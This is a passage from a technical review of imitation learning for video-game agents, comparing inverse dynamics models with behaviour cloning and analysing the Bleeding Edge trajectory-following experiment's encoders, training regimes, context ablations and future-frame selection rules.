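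If the learned IDM is closer to the true IDM than a BC policy trained on the same labels is to the expert, then the policy built on the IDM is also closer to the expert than the BC policy is. Morin and colleagues give two reasons to expect the IDM to be closer in many tasks, though they do not prove that it will be in every task.

### Inverse dynamics can be simpler than the policy

Their first reason is that working out which action connects two states is often easier than deciding where to go. In a maze where each action moves the agent one square, subtracting the old position from the new one reveals the action. A move from (4, 7) to (5, 7) gives (1, 0), which means "right". A linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each action and picks the highest, is enough for this:

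| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Right | x′ − x |
| Left | x − x′ |
| Up | y′ − y |
| Down | y − y′ |

The expert never walks into walls, so this rule is correct for every move in the recordings, whatever the size of the maze.

A linear classifier can't represent the policy for a winding maze. It divides the map into at most one region per action, and each region is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the expert goes right from the second square of a row, up from the fourth and right again from the sixth, the classifier must get at least one wrong, because any linear rule that assigns "right" to the second and sixth squares also assigns it to the fourth. The IDM needs only one subtraction, whereas the policy depends on the entire layout of the maze.

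Morin and colleagues tested this on mazes of 10 × 10, 20 × 20 and 50 × 50 squares with a deterministic expert, varying the share of positions that had action labels. With enough labels, the linear IDM chose the correct action at every position, but the linear BC policy always got some positions wrong. A five-layer BC network could also learn the entire maze, but with fewer labels it did worse than the linear IDM, and the gap grew with maze size.

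Another version of the test used pictures of the maze instead of coordinates. An IDM with one convolutional layer, which scans the images for small patterns, was again enough. It can subtract one picture from the other and look for the pattern that each move leaves in the difference. A BC policy with one such layer never reached perfect accuracy.

The IDM also did better when both models were five-layer networks, especially in the larger mazes, even though it has twice as many inputs and would normally need more data. Morin and colleagues suggest that this is because training tends to favour simple functions among those that fit the data, and the true IDM is simple.

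A test in a 10 × 10 maze, where the goal changed between runs, is more relevant to unseen trajectories. Without the goal as an input, BC could not choose the right action in every square. The IDM could, because moving from one square to the next takes the same action whatever the goal. With few labels, the IDM also outperformed a BC policy that received the goal. The video model received the goal and supplied the route in this test, a role the recording fills in trajectory following. An IDM can therefore follow a route that is absent from its training data if the movements along it are familiar.

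The argument weakens when actions have no visible effect. In a variant of the 50 × 50 maze, the agent sometimes stayed in place whatever it did. An IDM can't infer the action from two identical states, so its best estimate is whatever the expert usually does there. The true IDM then includes a copy of the expert's policy and is no longer linear. A linear IDM still worked well if the agent moved at least some of the time. When the agent never moved, the IDM and BC performed the same. A similar problem occurs when a game character pushes against a wall.

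### Inverse dynamics is often less random

The other reason is that knowing the future state can make the action less random. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, and the entropy of the action given the current and future states is never higher than its entropy given the current state alone. At the crossroads, it falls from one bit to zero. Models generally need more data to learn from noisy examples. In linear regression, for example, the variance of the estimated coefficients is proportional to the variance of the noise.

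To test this, Morin and colleagues used an open 20 × 20 grid where the agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the bottom right corner in 38 steps, the minimum. Any path that moves only right and down is optimal. They recorded 26 runs from each of three experts, who differed in how randomly they chose between the two moves. When few of the moves had action labels, BC reached the goal less often as the expert became more random. The success rate of the policy trained on the IDM's labels fell much less, because two consecutive squares always determine the move between them.

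The variance in Theorem 1 can therefore matter even for an agent that has to guess the future. In training, the IDM receives the recorded future, which removes the part of the variance that Δ measures, so the IDM can learn accurately from fewer labelled examples.

Complexity and randomness do not fully explain the gains. Across sixteen arcade-style games, Morin and colleagues found larger average gains in games with simple movement, but the gains correlated only imperfectly with the difference in entropy.

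### Where the route comes from

In the maze tests, the IDM worked with a perfect video model, which already contained the expert's route. A real video model would have to learn that route, which is the difficult part of the policy. It would also have to learn the randomness in players' choices, such as how often they take each road. Moving this learning to the video model is worthwhile when videos are plentiful and action labels are scarce. Morin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume videos of experts doing exactly the wanted task, which may be hard to find.

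Schäfer and colleagues' analysis also suggests that extra data can help. More recordings of the same task, even without actions, can make the state predictor more accurate and reduce its bias. Recordings of other tasks in the same environment can reduce the IDM's estimation variance, as can recordings of unskilled players if K = 1, because the action that moves a character one step usually doesn't depend on the player's skill. Over many steps, an unskilled player may reach the same place by a different route, so the first action may differ from the expert's.

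*ForceWAM* uses this kind of data, training its IDM on play recordings as well as demonstrations of the task. Even if the robot accomplishes nothing useful during play, each stretch of the recording pairs a sequence of actions with the images and forces that followed.

Extra data can't explain PIDM's gains in Schäfer and colleagues' experiments, because the state predictor and the IDM used the same recordings. In one test, Δ can't explain them either. They replaced the human player in the 2D tasks with a planner that always takes the same action in the same state. The action then has no variance, so Δ is 0 and even knowing the true future could not improve on the best possible BC policy. Yet PIDM needed fewer recordings than it had with human data, while BC did worse in the task where they compared the two.

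Schäfer and colleagues link PIDM's improvement to more accurate state predictions. They suspect that BC struggled because the planner's runs covered so few states. The lookup may also have helped because it always returns a state from a recorded run, which gives an agent that has drifted a target back on the path. That would reduce accumulating errors, which Theorem 1 does not cover.

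## The Bleeding Edge experiment

Marko Tot, David Bignell and colleagues used the game *Bleeding Edge* to test how well an agent follows a route missing from its training data when it receives the right future frames. They presented the results in *Adapting a World Model for Trajectory Following in a 3D Game* at a 2025 workshop on world models. They trained agents in three ways. General training used a large collection of varied human play, specific training used 30 runs of a single route, and fine-tuning used the large collection first and then the 30 runs.

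### Data and agents

The large dataset holds 71,940 recordings from 8,788 matches that people played on the Sky Garden map between September 2020 and October 2022. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same recordings and gives their total length as 9,875 hours, which averages about eight minutes per recording. These were ordinary matches between teams of four, with thirteen playable characters, so the data include combat and beginners' mistakes as well as purposeful journeys across the map.

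Each recording contains the video, the player's position and the controller inputs. Tot and colleagues kept ten of the sixty time steps in each second and shrank each image to 128 × 128 pixels. An agent therefore receives one second of the past and one second of the future, at ten steps each.

At every step, the agent outputs the state of twelve buttons and two sticks. Each stick has a horizontal and a vertical axis, and the agent picks one of eleven positions on each, so it can choose left or right at a crossroads instead of averaging the two.

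The agents differ in their encoder and in their policy head, which turns the encoded past and future into an action. One of the three encoders is ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained from random weights on only the game recordings. Another is DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder already trained on a large and varied collection of real-world images. Tot and colleagues trained four more layers on top of it.

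The remaining encoder comes from the World and Human Action Model (WHAM), also known as Muse, which can generate game images, controller actions or both. Its developers trained it only on *Bleeding Edge*, according to Microsoft Research's *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*. The training data covered seven years of human play, according to a news release in Scimex's *Could the next triple-A game be designed by AI?* WHAM breaks each image into 256 tokens and each action into 16, so each time step takes 272 tokens. In early tests, Tot and colleagues found that an IDM gets too little training signal when it predicts only one action per 272 tokens. They therefore compressed WHAM's output for each step into one vector for the image and one for the action.

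One of the two policy heads is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network that receives all the encoded steps joined into one vector. The other uses the architecture of GPT, a transformer first built for language, and processes the steps as a sequence. During training, the GPT head also predicts actions from shorter stretches of the past, so each example trains it on several decisions with histories of different lengths. Pairing each of the three encoders with each head gives six agents.

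Training consisted of 200,000 updates with 64 examples each, or 12.8 million examples. The large dataset has about 355 million time steps, so an agent in general training seldom trained on the same time step twice. In specific training, if each of the 30 runs lasted half a minute, they would contain only 9,000 time steps, and the agent would train on each one more than a thousand times.

### The test routes

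Tot and colleagues kept eight recordings out of the training data for testing. The three Jumppad recordings start on a small island where players begin a match. According to Jelley and colleagues, a player has to cross it to reach one of three jumppads, which throw the character onto different parts of the main island. This takes a good player about ten seconds. The three Benchmark recordings make complex turns through different areas of Sky Garden. The last two, Dojo Ramp and Dojo Gong, lead through the practice level, which is not in the large dataset.

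Each agent attempted each route ten times, and the published scores are medians, meaning the average of the fifth- and sixth-highest scores. Because scores cannot exceed 1, a median of 1.00 means that at least six attempts were perfect or very nearly so. The other four may have failed at any point along the route.

### How AUC and the Future Index ratio work

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how close the agent stays to the recorded path over the whole run. Dynamic time warping first pairs the points of the two paths, so an agent that takes the right path a little more slowly loses almost nothing. If d_t is the distance between the two points in pair t, the coverage f(r) is the share of pairs with d_t smaller than a radius r. The AUC is the average coverage over all radii up to R,

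AUC = (1/R) ∫₀ᴿ f(r) dr,

where R is the greatest distance that the recording reaches from its own starting point. A pair counts as covered for all radii between d_t and R, which make up a fraction 1 − d_t/R of the range. The AUC can therefore be written more simply as

AUC = average of max(0, 1 − d_t/R).

The Future Index ratio (FI) is the share of the recording that the agent follows before its first significant deviation, so nothing the agent does afterwards affects it.

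Suppose a recording goes straight ahead for ten metres, one metre per step, so that R = 10, and suppose that any distance above half a metre is a significant deviation. Three agents attempt the route:

| Agent | Distance from the recording at steps 1 to 10 (metres) | AUC | FI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after six steps | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| Strays two metres sideways at steps 3 and 4, then returns | 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
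| Never moves | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.45 | 0 |

For the agent that stops, the AUC is (6 × 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6)/10 = 0.90, although it never reaches the end. An agent that doesn't move still gets 0.45, which approaches 0.5 as the steps get smaller. An agent that has failed completely can therefore have an AUC of 0.6 or 0.7.

FI has the opposite weakness because it gives no credit for recovery. The agent that strays and returns completes the route but scores only 0.2. Together, the two measures show whether a low FI comes from a brief detour or a real failure. In the experiment, how far an agent can deviate before its FI drops also depends on the radius used to decide when the recording moves to its next frame, so FI is comparable only between agents that use the same rule.

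### Results of general training

ConvNeXt-GPT, which has a ConvNeXt encoder and a GPT head, did best after general training, with a mean AUC of 0.86 and a mean FI of 0.73. The table gives the FI of all six agents on every route, and the last column averages the eight values in each row. The eight values for ConvNeXt-MLP average 0.60, although the paper reports a mean of 0.55.

| Agent | Jumppad left | Jumppad right | Jumppad mid | Benchmark 0 | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Dojo Ramp | Dojo Gong | Mean |
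|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-GPT | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2-GPT | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt-MLP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| DINOv2-MLP | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| WHAM-GPT | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
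| WHAM-MLP | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

All six agents did fairly well on the Jumppad routes. These are short, and because players start their matches on this island, the training data should contain the journey tens of thousands of times. An agent also needs to know which jumppad to take, and the recording shows this.

Jelley and colleagues trained a BC agent on the same data without giving it future frames. It reached a jumppad in 56% of 1,000 attempts and favoured the middle one, as human players do. ConvNeXt-GPT followed at least 96% of the recording to each of the three jumppads. The gap is not due to the future frames alone, because the BC agent also had a different architecture and started without any history at one of four points chosen at random.

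The agents differed much more on the Benchmark routes. With the GPT head, the average FI over the three routes was 0.81 for ConvNeXt, 0.59 for DINOv2 and 0.34 for WHAM. With the MLP head, it was 0.49, 0.35 and 0.14, respectively. The GPT head was better with every encoder, and ConvNeXt was the best encoder with either head. The paths drawn for Benchmark 1 fit this ranking. ConvNeXt-GPT left the route in only one of the runs shown, DINOv2-GPT sometimes recovered from small deviations and finished, and WHAM-GPT mostly wandered.

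Even the best agent usually followed less than half of Benchmark 0. The agents had trained on this map for the equivalent of months of play, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the failure, and the agent also had a view of where to go. Accumulating error is a more likely cause, since every complex turn is another chance to leave the path. Other possible causes include a stretch of the route that few players took or a moving obstacle that was in a different position.

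Every agent failed on the Dojo routes, with FI between 0.09 and 0.29. The choice of encoder and head made little difference here, unlike on Sky Garden. The agents' average FI ranges from 0.49 to 0.89 over the six Sky Garden routes, but only from about 0.16 to 0.24 over the two Dojo routes. No agent scored below 0.21 on Dojo Ramp, so the first fifth of that route may require little more than moving forward. ConvNeXt-GPT's AUC of 0.69 on Dojo Ramp could suggest partial success, but its FI there was only 0.29, and Tot and colleagues describe the movement in the Dojo as arbitrary.

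### Training on thirty runs of one route

For specific training and fine-tuning, Tot and colleagues used 30 near-identical runs of Dojo Ramp and tested the agents on the held-out Dojo Ramp recording. They left out WHAM because it depends on a large dataset, which specific training assumes is unavailable. That reason doesn't apply to fine-tuning, where the large dataset is available, so it remains unknown how a fine-tuned WHAM agent would have done. The other four agents scored as follows:

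| Agent | FI, general | FI, specific | FI, fine-tuned | AUC, general | AUC, specific | AUC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-MLP | 0.22 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| DINOv2-MLP | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ConvNeXt-GPT | 0.29 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| DINOv2-GPT | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Three of the four agents learned the route almost perfectly from the 30 runs alone. If each run lasted half a minute, that is 15 minutes of play, and it helped them more on this route than 9,875 hours on another map. The FI of the fourth agent, ConvNeXt-MLP, rose only from 0.22 to 0.26.

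All four agents did much better after fine-tuning than after general training. This doesn't show that broad pretraining was useful, because the 30 runs alone might have been enough. Comparing fine-tuning with specific training measures the value of pretraining. Only ConvNeXt-MLP needed the large dataset to learn the route, and pretraining raised its FI by 0.74. DINOv2-MLP did considerably worse with pretraining, which lowered its FI by 0.33. Pretraining raised the FI of ConvNeXt-GPT by 0.02 and lowered that of DINOv2-GPT by 0.08.

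After fine-tuning, both heads reached an FI of 1.00 with ConvNeXt, but with DINOv2 the GPT head reached 0.92 and the MLP head only 0.67. The abstract describes the two heads' results as comparable, which is true with ConvNeXt but not with DINOv2.

All 30 runs take the same route, so the agent does not need future frames to choose between behaviours. In specific training, agents without future frames did about as well as agents with them. A perfect score on Dojo Ramp is therefore evidence that the agent has learned this route, not that it has become better at following recordings.

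### Why ConvNeXt gained from broad data

Tot and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt's gains to training it from scratch. Thirty near-identical runs show the same walls from almost the same angles, in the same order. An encoder that starts with random weights can learn any pattern in these images that predicts the player's action, and a patch of colour at a certain place on the screen may be enough. If the agent arrives half a metre further to the left, the patch is elsewhere and the prediction fails. Pomerleau's network similarly relied on the ditch beside the road.

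The large dataset makes such shortcuts less useful. It contains floors, walls, edges and ramps at many distances and angles, along with the actions that players took there, and a patch of colour that predicts the player's action in one place won't predict it in the next. An encoder that has learned to predict actions from all these images is more likely to represent the shape of the surroundings and the direction of movement. These features remain useful in the Dojo, even if the agent can't yet navigate it, so the agent only has to learn from the 30 runs how to connect them with the new route. This explanation fits the scores, although the experiment did not examine what the encoders had learned.

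The encoder is only part of the explanation, because ConvNeXt-GPT also started from scratch and reached an FI of 0.98 with the 30 runs alone. The policy head must have mattered too. The MLP has separate weights for every position in its input. If each of the 20 time steps supplies a vector of 1,024 numbers, the first layer receives 20,480 numbers, and many different settings of its weights would fit a few thousand similar examples. A transformer uses the same weights for every step, and this one also learned from shortened histories. DINOv2-MLP scored 1.00 after the same training, so the MLP didn't fail with every encoder. Only the combination of an untrained encoder and the MLP head failed, and it also gained the most from the large dataset.

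Jelley and colleagues found a smaller benefit of the same kind on the jumppad island. Their agent also had a convolutional encoder trained from scratch, joined to a GPT-style transformer. They trained one copy only on 300 selected runs, 100 to each jumppad, and pretrained another on the large dataset before training it on the same 300 runs. The copy without pretraining failed to reach any jumppad in about 20% of attempts, and the pretrained copy in about 10%. Although a third of the selected runs went to the left jumppad, the copy without pretraining reached it in fewer than 10% of attempts, compared with over 30% for the pretrained copy.

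Jelley and colleagues also noticed that the two copies dealt with mistakes differently. Sometimes an agent ran past a jumppad and hit the wall behind it. The pretrained agent could turn round and go back to the jumppad, while the agent without pretraining kept running into the wall. The 300 selected runs all went straight to a jumppad, so they contained no example of turning back, but ordinary matches contain plenty of people who miss something and turn round. Broad data can therefore help an agent recover from drift, which is a separate benefit from a better encoder. They present this observation as anecdotal because they watched the agents but did not count the cases.

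### Why DINOv2 gained nothing

The large dataset mainly gave ConvNeXt features that work on many kinds of images. DINOv2 already had such features, so it had less to gain. DINOv2's success after specific training shows that its features contain enough information to follow the ramp. Schäfer and colleagues had a similar result with another pretrained encoder, Theia. They left Theia unchanged, and agents trained on up to 30 runs of the Tour route in the same level reached most of the route's milestones.

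This doesn't explain why pretraining made the DINOv2 agents worse. General training adapts the layers above DINOv2 and the policy head to play on Sky Garden. Fine-tuning then has to undo whatever doesn't suit the Dojo, while an agent that starts from random weights has nothing to undo. If fine-tuning is too short or its steps are too small, some of the old responses may remain and send the agent the wrong way at a few points on the route, which is enough to lower FI. Fine-tuning for different lengths would test this explanation. If it is correct, DINOv2-MLP's score should rise from 0.67 towards 1.00 as fine-tuning continues.

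Chance may also have played a part. The ten attempts show how much one trained agent's runs vary, but not how much the result would change if the agent were retrained. Retraining can change results a lot. Schäfer, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games*, trained every agent three times, and one of their agents for the shooting game *Counter-Strike* averaged 11.7 kills per minute with a standard deviation of 8.4 between training runs. In the *Bleeding Edge* experiment, the drop from 1.00 to 0.92 for DINOv2-GPT could easily be noise. The drop from 1.00 to 0.67 and the rise from 0.26 to 1.00 are harder to dismiss, but each comes from one agent on one route.

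In other games, neither kind of encoder was consistently better. In their encoder study, Schäfer and colleagues compared 22 encoders for BC agents. In *Minecraft*, the best agent with the pretrained encoder DINOv2 chopped down a tree in 32% of attempts, compared with 24% for the best agent with an encoder trained from scratch. In *Counter-Strike*, the best agent with an encoder trained from scratch made 17.4 kills per minute, compared with 6.0 for the best agent with a pretrained encoder. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the pretrained encoders lose details that matter on the map used, where enemies stand out little from a grey background.

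The researchers had also expected pretrained encoders to cope better with small datasets. But cutting the *Minecraft* data to a tenth, about four minutes of play, roughly halved the success rates of both the best DINOv2 agent (from 32% to 15%) and the best agent trained from scratch (from 24% to 10%). They suggest that with so little data, the policy may limit performance more than the encoder does. The 30 runs of Dojo Ramp are consistent with this, since an encoder without pretraining did well with one head and failed with the other.

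Small images may have put DINOv2 at a disadvantage in general training. Tot and colleagues reduced the images to 128 × 128 pixels before encoding them, while the DINOv2 agents in the encoder study received 224 × 224 pixels. That study found that encoders trained from scratch did about as well with small images as with larger ones, but it did not test whether this is also true of DINOv2. ConvNeXt's lead on Sky Garden may therefore be partly a result of the resolution.

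WHAM's poor scores are more surprising, because it was the only encoder already trained on the game. WHAM-GPT also had a lower training loss than the agents with the other two encoders, but this did not carry over to the live game. Tot and colleagues suggest that the cause is how WHAM encodes its input. ConvNeXt and DINOv2 encode each image separately from the action, while WHAM mixes images and actions from the start, which may make it harder for the policy head to use them in new combinations. Compressing 272 tokens into two vectors may also have discarded useful details. The comparison tests only one way of using a world model as an encoder, and another way of extracting information from WHAM might have worked better.

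### The Dojo changes the map and the route together

Dojo Ramp differs from the large dataset in both its route and its surroundings, and the 30 runs made the agents familiar with both at once. The test that would separate the two is missing:

| Test | Map in the training data? | Route in the training data? | FI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Garden routes after general training | Yes | Probably, at least in parts | 0.09 to 1.00 |
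| Dojo Ramp after general training | No | No | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| Dojo Ramp after specific training or fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | 0.26 to 1.00 |
| Dojo Ramp after training on other routes in the Dojo | Yes | No | No result |

Fine-tuning ConvNeXt-GPT on thirty varied runs through the Dojo, none of them up the ramp, and then giving it the Dojo Ramp recording would test whether unfamiliar surroundings were the main obstacle. If the agent followed the recording, they were, and it could already follow a new route before fine-tuning. If it failed, the main obstacle was something else, and the agent would need examples of the route itself.

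The existing results provide some indirect evidence about the surroundings explanation. The DINOv2 agents succeeded after specific training, so their earlier failure can't be because the encoder is unable to represent the Dojo at all. Before that training, however, the layers above the encoder had only received images of Sky Garden, so they may have been unable to interpret its output in the Dojo. The best FI in Benchmark 0 was only 0.48 even though the map was familiar, so some of the failure in the Dojo might have occurred even if the level had looked like Sky Garden.

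Fine-tuning can also help when the map is already familiar. On the jumppad island, Jelley and colleagues' agent reached a jumppad in 56% of attempts before fine-tuning on the 300 selected runs and in 89% afterwards, although the large dataset already included the island. The selected runs all used the same character as the test and ended at a jumppad, so the agent may have benefited from seeing that character more often, from cleaner examples, or from both.

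Fine-tuning made the agent fail less often, but the agent still had no signal indicating which jumppad someone wanted. The 300 runs were divided equally among the jumppads, and the fine-tuned agent also spread its visits more evenly among them. To make it choose a particular jumppad almost every time, Jelley and colleagues ranked its runs by whether they reached the preferred one and how quickly, trained a reward model on these rankings, and used that model to improve the agent by trial and error in the game.

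Tot and colleagues fine-tuned their agents on only one behaviour, and all the examples followed the same route. Fine-tuning on a route with several acceptable variants, or on a mixture of routes, would make the future frames matter again and might favour a different encoder or head. They also tested only movement with a single character. Results might differ in combat, where the timing of a button press can decide the outcome.

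They did not test any agent on a different behaviour after training it on Dojo Ramp, so the experiment does not show whether fine-tuning damaged the ability to follow routes on Sky Garden, where ConvNeXt-GPT had done well. It also does not show whether the fine-tuned agents still used the recording. Testing them on Dojo Gong, which was already one of the eight test routes, could have answered this second question. Given the Dojo Gong recording as its future, an agent that had memorised the ramp would probably still go up the ramp, while one that had mainly learned what the Dojo looks like would follow the recording to the gong.

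## Ablations of past and future context

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a model's input and measure how its performance changes. Bignell and colleagues did this with ConvNeXt-GPT, their best agent after general training. They compared the full model, which receives ten steps (one second) each of past and future, with versions that receive a single step of the past, the future or both, and with a BC agent that receives no future. The table gives the FI, the share of each recording that the agent followed before its first significant deviation.

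| Route | BC | 1 past, 1 future | 10 past, 1 future | 1 past, 10 future | 10 past, 10 future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumppad left | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Jumppad right | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Jumppad mid | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Benchmark 0 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Benchmark 1 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Benchmark 2 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
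| Dojo Ramp | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Dojo Gong | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

With one step of past and one step of future context, mean FI was 0.69, compared with 0.45 for BC. Extending both windows to ten steps added only 0.04. BC had a perfect score on Jumppad mid, where the character only has to run forward. On the Benchmark routes, which are full of turns, it averaged 0.27, compared with 0.65 for the agent with one step each way. We would expect this if BC fails mainly because it lacks information about which way to turn. But a future frame also gives an agent that has drifted a target to steer back towards, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

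A longer past seems to have helped on the harder routes. On the Benchmark routes, going from one past step to ten raised average FI from 0.65 to 0.72 with one future step, and from 0.62 to 0.81 with ten future steps. A single frame doesn't show how fast the character is moving or the camera is turning, which may matter more in a series of turns than on a short run to a jumppad. A longer future helped on these routes only when the past was also longer.

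Removing the images lowered performance far more than removing the controller actions. Mean FI was 0.70 without actions and 0.47 without images. The agent without images scored between 0.80 and 1.00 on the Jumppad routes but averaged only 0.28 on the Benchmark routes. This agent works much like a replay of the stored inputs, except that the rule for choosing the future step uses the character's true position, so the replay can pause when the character falls behind. Its mean FI was about the same as that of the BC agent, which has images but no future context.

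The full model's AUC values for this comparison in the paper's appendix average 0.77, but the reported mean is 0.86. Its AUC values in the context-length comparison do average 0.86, and its FI values are the same in both comparisons.

### A long future in an unfamiliar level

The agents rank differently on Dojo Ramp. The two agents with one future step reached FIs of 0.45 and 0.40, while the two with ten reached 0.23 and 0.29. All four failed to follow the route, but those with the longer future failed sooner. On Dojo Gong, the agent with one past step and ten future steps was again the worst, at 0.04, although the full model did as well as the agent with one step each way.

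If long context does harm in the Dojo, the harm comes from the future window, since lengthening the past did little harm. With one future step, a longer past lowered FI from 0.45 to 0.40 on Dojo Ramp and raised it from 0.18 to 0.21 on Dojo Gong. With ten future steps, it raised FI on both routes. These results count against one possible explanation, that every frame from the Dojo differs from the training images and a longer window therefore gives the policy more input that it can't interpret. That should apply to past frames as well.

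The evidence for even this is thin, because each column of the table describes one trained model and each score is a median of ten attempts. In another experiment, DINOv2-MLP trained on 30 runs of Dojo Ramp reached an FI of 1.00 without future steps, 0.85 with one and 1.00 with ten. There is no obvious reason why one step should hurt when ten do not, so the drop of 0.15 may well be chance. The gap between 0.45 and 0.29 on Dojo Ramp is only slightly larger. Training each version several times and testing it on more recordings from the Dojo would show whether the gap is real.

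### When every run takes the same route

In general training, BC reached an FI of only 0.21 on Dojo Ramp. After training on the 30 near-identical runs of that route, BC agents did as well as agents with a view of the future:

| Agent | FI with no future | FI with 1 future step | FI with 10 future steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-MLP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| DINOv2-MLP | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| ConvNeXt-GPT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
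| DINOv2-GPT | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variance theorem explains this. The benefit of a known future, Δ, is the variance of the mean action across different futures. When all 30 players turn left at a corner, the past second of play shows where the agent is on the route, and that position determines both the next action and what follows. The future frame then adds no information, so Δ is close to 0.

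Training therefore doesn't push the policy to use the future, since a network that ignores the recording gets the same loss as one that relies on it. ConvNeXt-MLP's failure also can't be due to missing information about the route, because its FI stayed at 0.26 whatever future it received.

### The agent's past and the recording's future

In training, the past always fits the future from the recording, but when the agent plays, its own past may not. For example, the agent may be a metre to the left of the recorded path or half a second late.

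Whether this mismatch does harm depends on the training data. Suppose the agent is a metre too far to the left, and the future frame shows the view from the middle of the path. In the recordings, a player's view changes in this way only if the player moves to the right. If the data contain many such movements in similar places, an IDM will output a move to the right, which corrects the error. If all the recorded players ran down the middle, the combination is new to the model and its output is unpredictable. The output is also unpredictable for large deviations, such as ten metres, because no recorded player moved that far in a fraction of a second.

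Bignell and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains why WHAM-GPT followed recordings poorly despite its low training loss. The training loss measures how well a model predicts actions when the past and future come from the same run, and a model can reduce it by learning regularities that hold only in that case. For example, if a player was pushing the stick forward just before the missing action and just after it, the missing action is almost certainly "forward" too. A model that fills in actions this way will predict recordings very well while making little use of the images. It is less reliable in the live game, where the actions before and after come from different runs.

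WHAM may be especially prone to this because it was originally trained to predict how sequences of images and actions continue, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. If relying on recorded actions were a serious problem for agents of this kind in general, removing the actions should also have helped ConvNeXt-GPT in the Dojo. The results there were mixed, with FI going from 0.29 to 0.27 on Dojo Ramp and from 0.18 to 0.32 on Dojo Gong.

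A BC agent can suffer from a related mismatch by accident. In *Game-TARS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a game-playing agent on recordings from many games and found that small delays in their recording software attached each action to a slightly later frame, which already showed the action's effect. A model trained on such data can learn to infer the action from its effect, as an IDM does, but when it plays, the effect doesn't exist until the model has acted. The researchers fixed the recordings by tracking the on-screen cursor and matching its movements to the recorded mouse inputs.

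### Four rules for choosing the future frame

An agent that follows a recording needs a rule for choosing which part to use as the future. Let t be the time since the start of the run, x the character's position, τ(u) the recorded position at step u, and t′ the step at which the future window begins.

The Static rule ignores the character's position and always looks K steps ahead of the clock:

t′ = t + K.

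If the character gets stuck behind a box for two seconds, the future frame keeps advancing and stays two seconds too far ahead for the rest of the run.

The Closest rule finds the recorded position nearest to the character and looks K steps ahead of that:

t′ = argmin_u ‖τ(u) − x‖ + K.

A delay no longer matters, because the window depends only on where the character is. But the rule can fail when the recording visits the same place twice. If the route loops and crosses itself, two recorded steps are equally close at the crossing, and the rule doesn't account for whether the character has already gone round the loop. It may send the character round again or skip the loop. The rule can also fail at a long pause. If the recorded player stands still for three seconds and the agent receives only one second of the future, every frame in the window shows the player standing still. The agent then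 stands still too, so the rule keeps returning the same window.

The Radius rule moves the window forward by one step if the character is within a distance r of the recorded position at t′, and otherwise leaves it where it is:

t′ ← t′ + 1 if ‖τ(t′) − x‖ ≤ r.

Since t′ can only increase, the rule handles loops and pauses correctly. But a character outside the radius gets the same future window until it comes back, which it may be unable to do. The window also can't catch up with a character that has got ahead of it.

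The Inner-Outer rule handles this with two distances. If the recorded position at t′ is within the inner radius of the character, the window moves forward until that position is outside the radius. If the position is between the inner and outer radius, the window moves forward by one step, and if it is beyond the outer radius, the window does not move. This lets the window catch up, but it would also skip a pause or a small loop, because those frames all lie within the inner radius.

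| Rule | Uses the character's position? | Can skip ahead? | Can go back? | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | No | No | No | 0.84 |
| Closest | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.88 |
| Radius | Yes | No | No | 0.86 |
| Inner-Outer | Yes | Yes | No | 0.85 |

Closest did best overall, but Bignell and colleagues used Radius in their other experiments. Radius did slightly better than Closest with the Dojo routes excluded, where the agent moved arbitrarily under every rule. Radius also avoids the problem with loops, although none of the test routes contained one.

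The scores are too close to establish a ranking. AUC compresses the differences and largely ignores timing, which the Static rule gets wrong. The comparison also favours Radius and Inner-Outer, because the researchers chose the radii separately for each test recording by trying several values on it. Static and Closest have no radius to adjust, yet Closest still came first.

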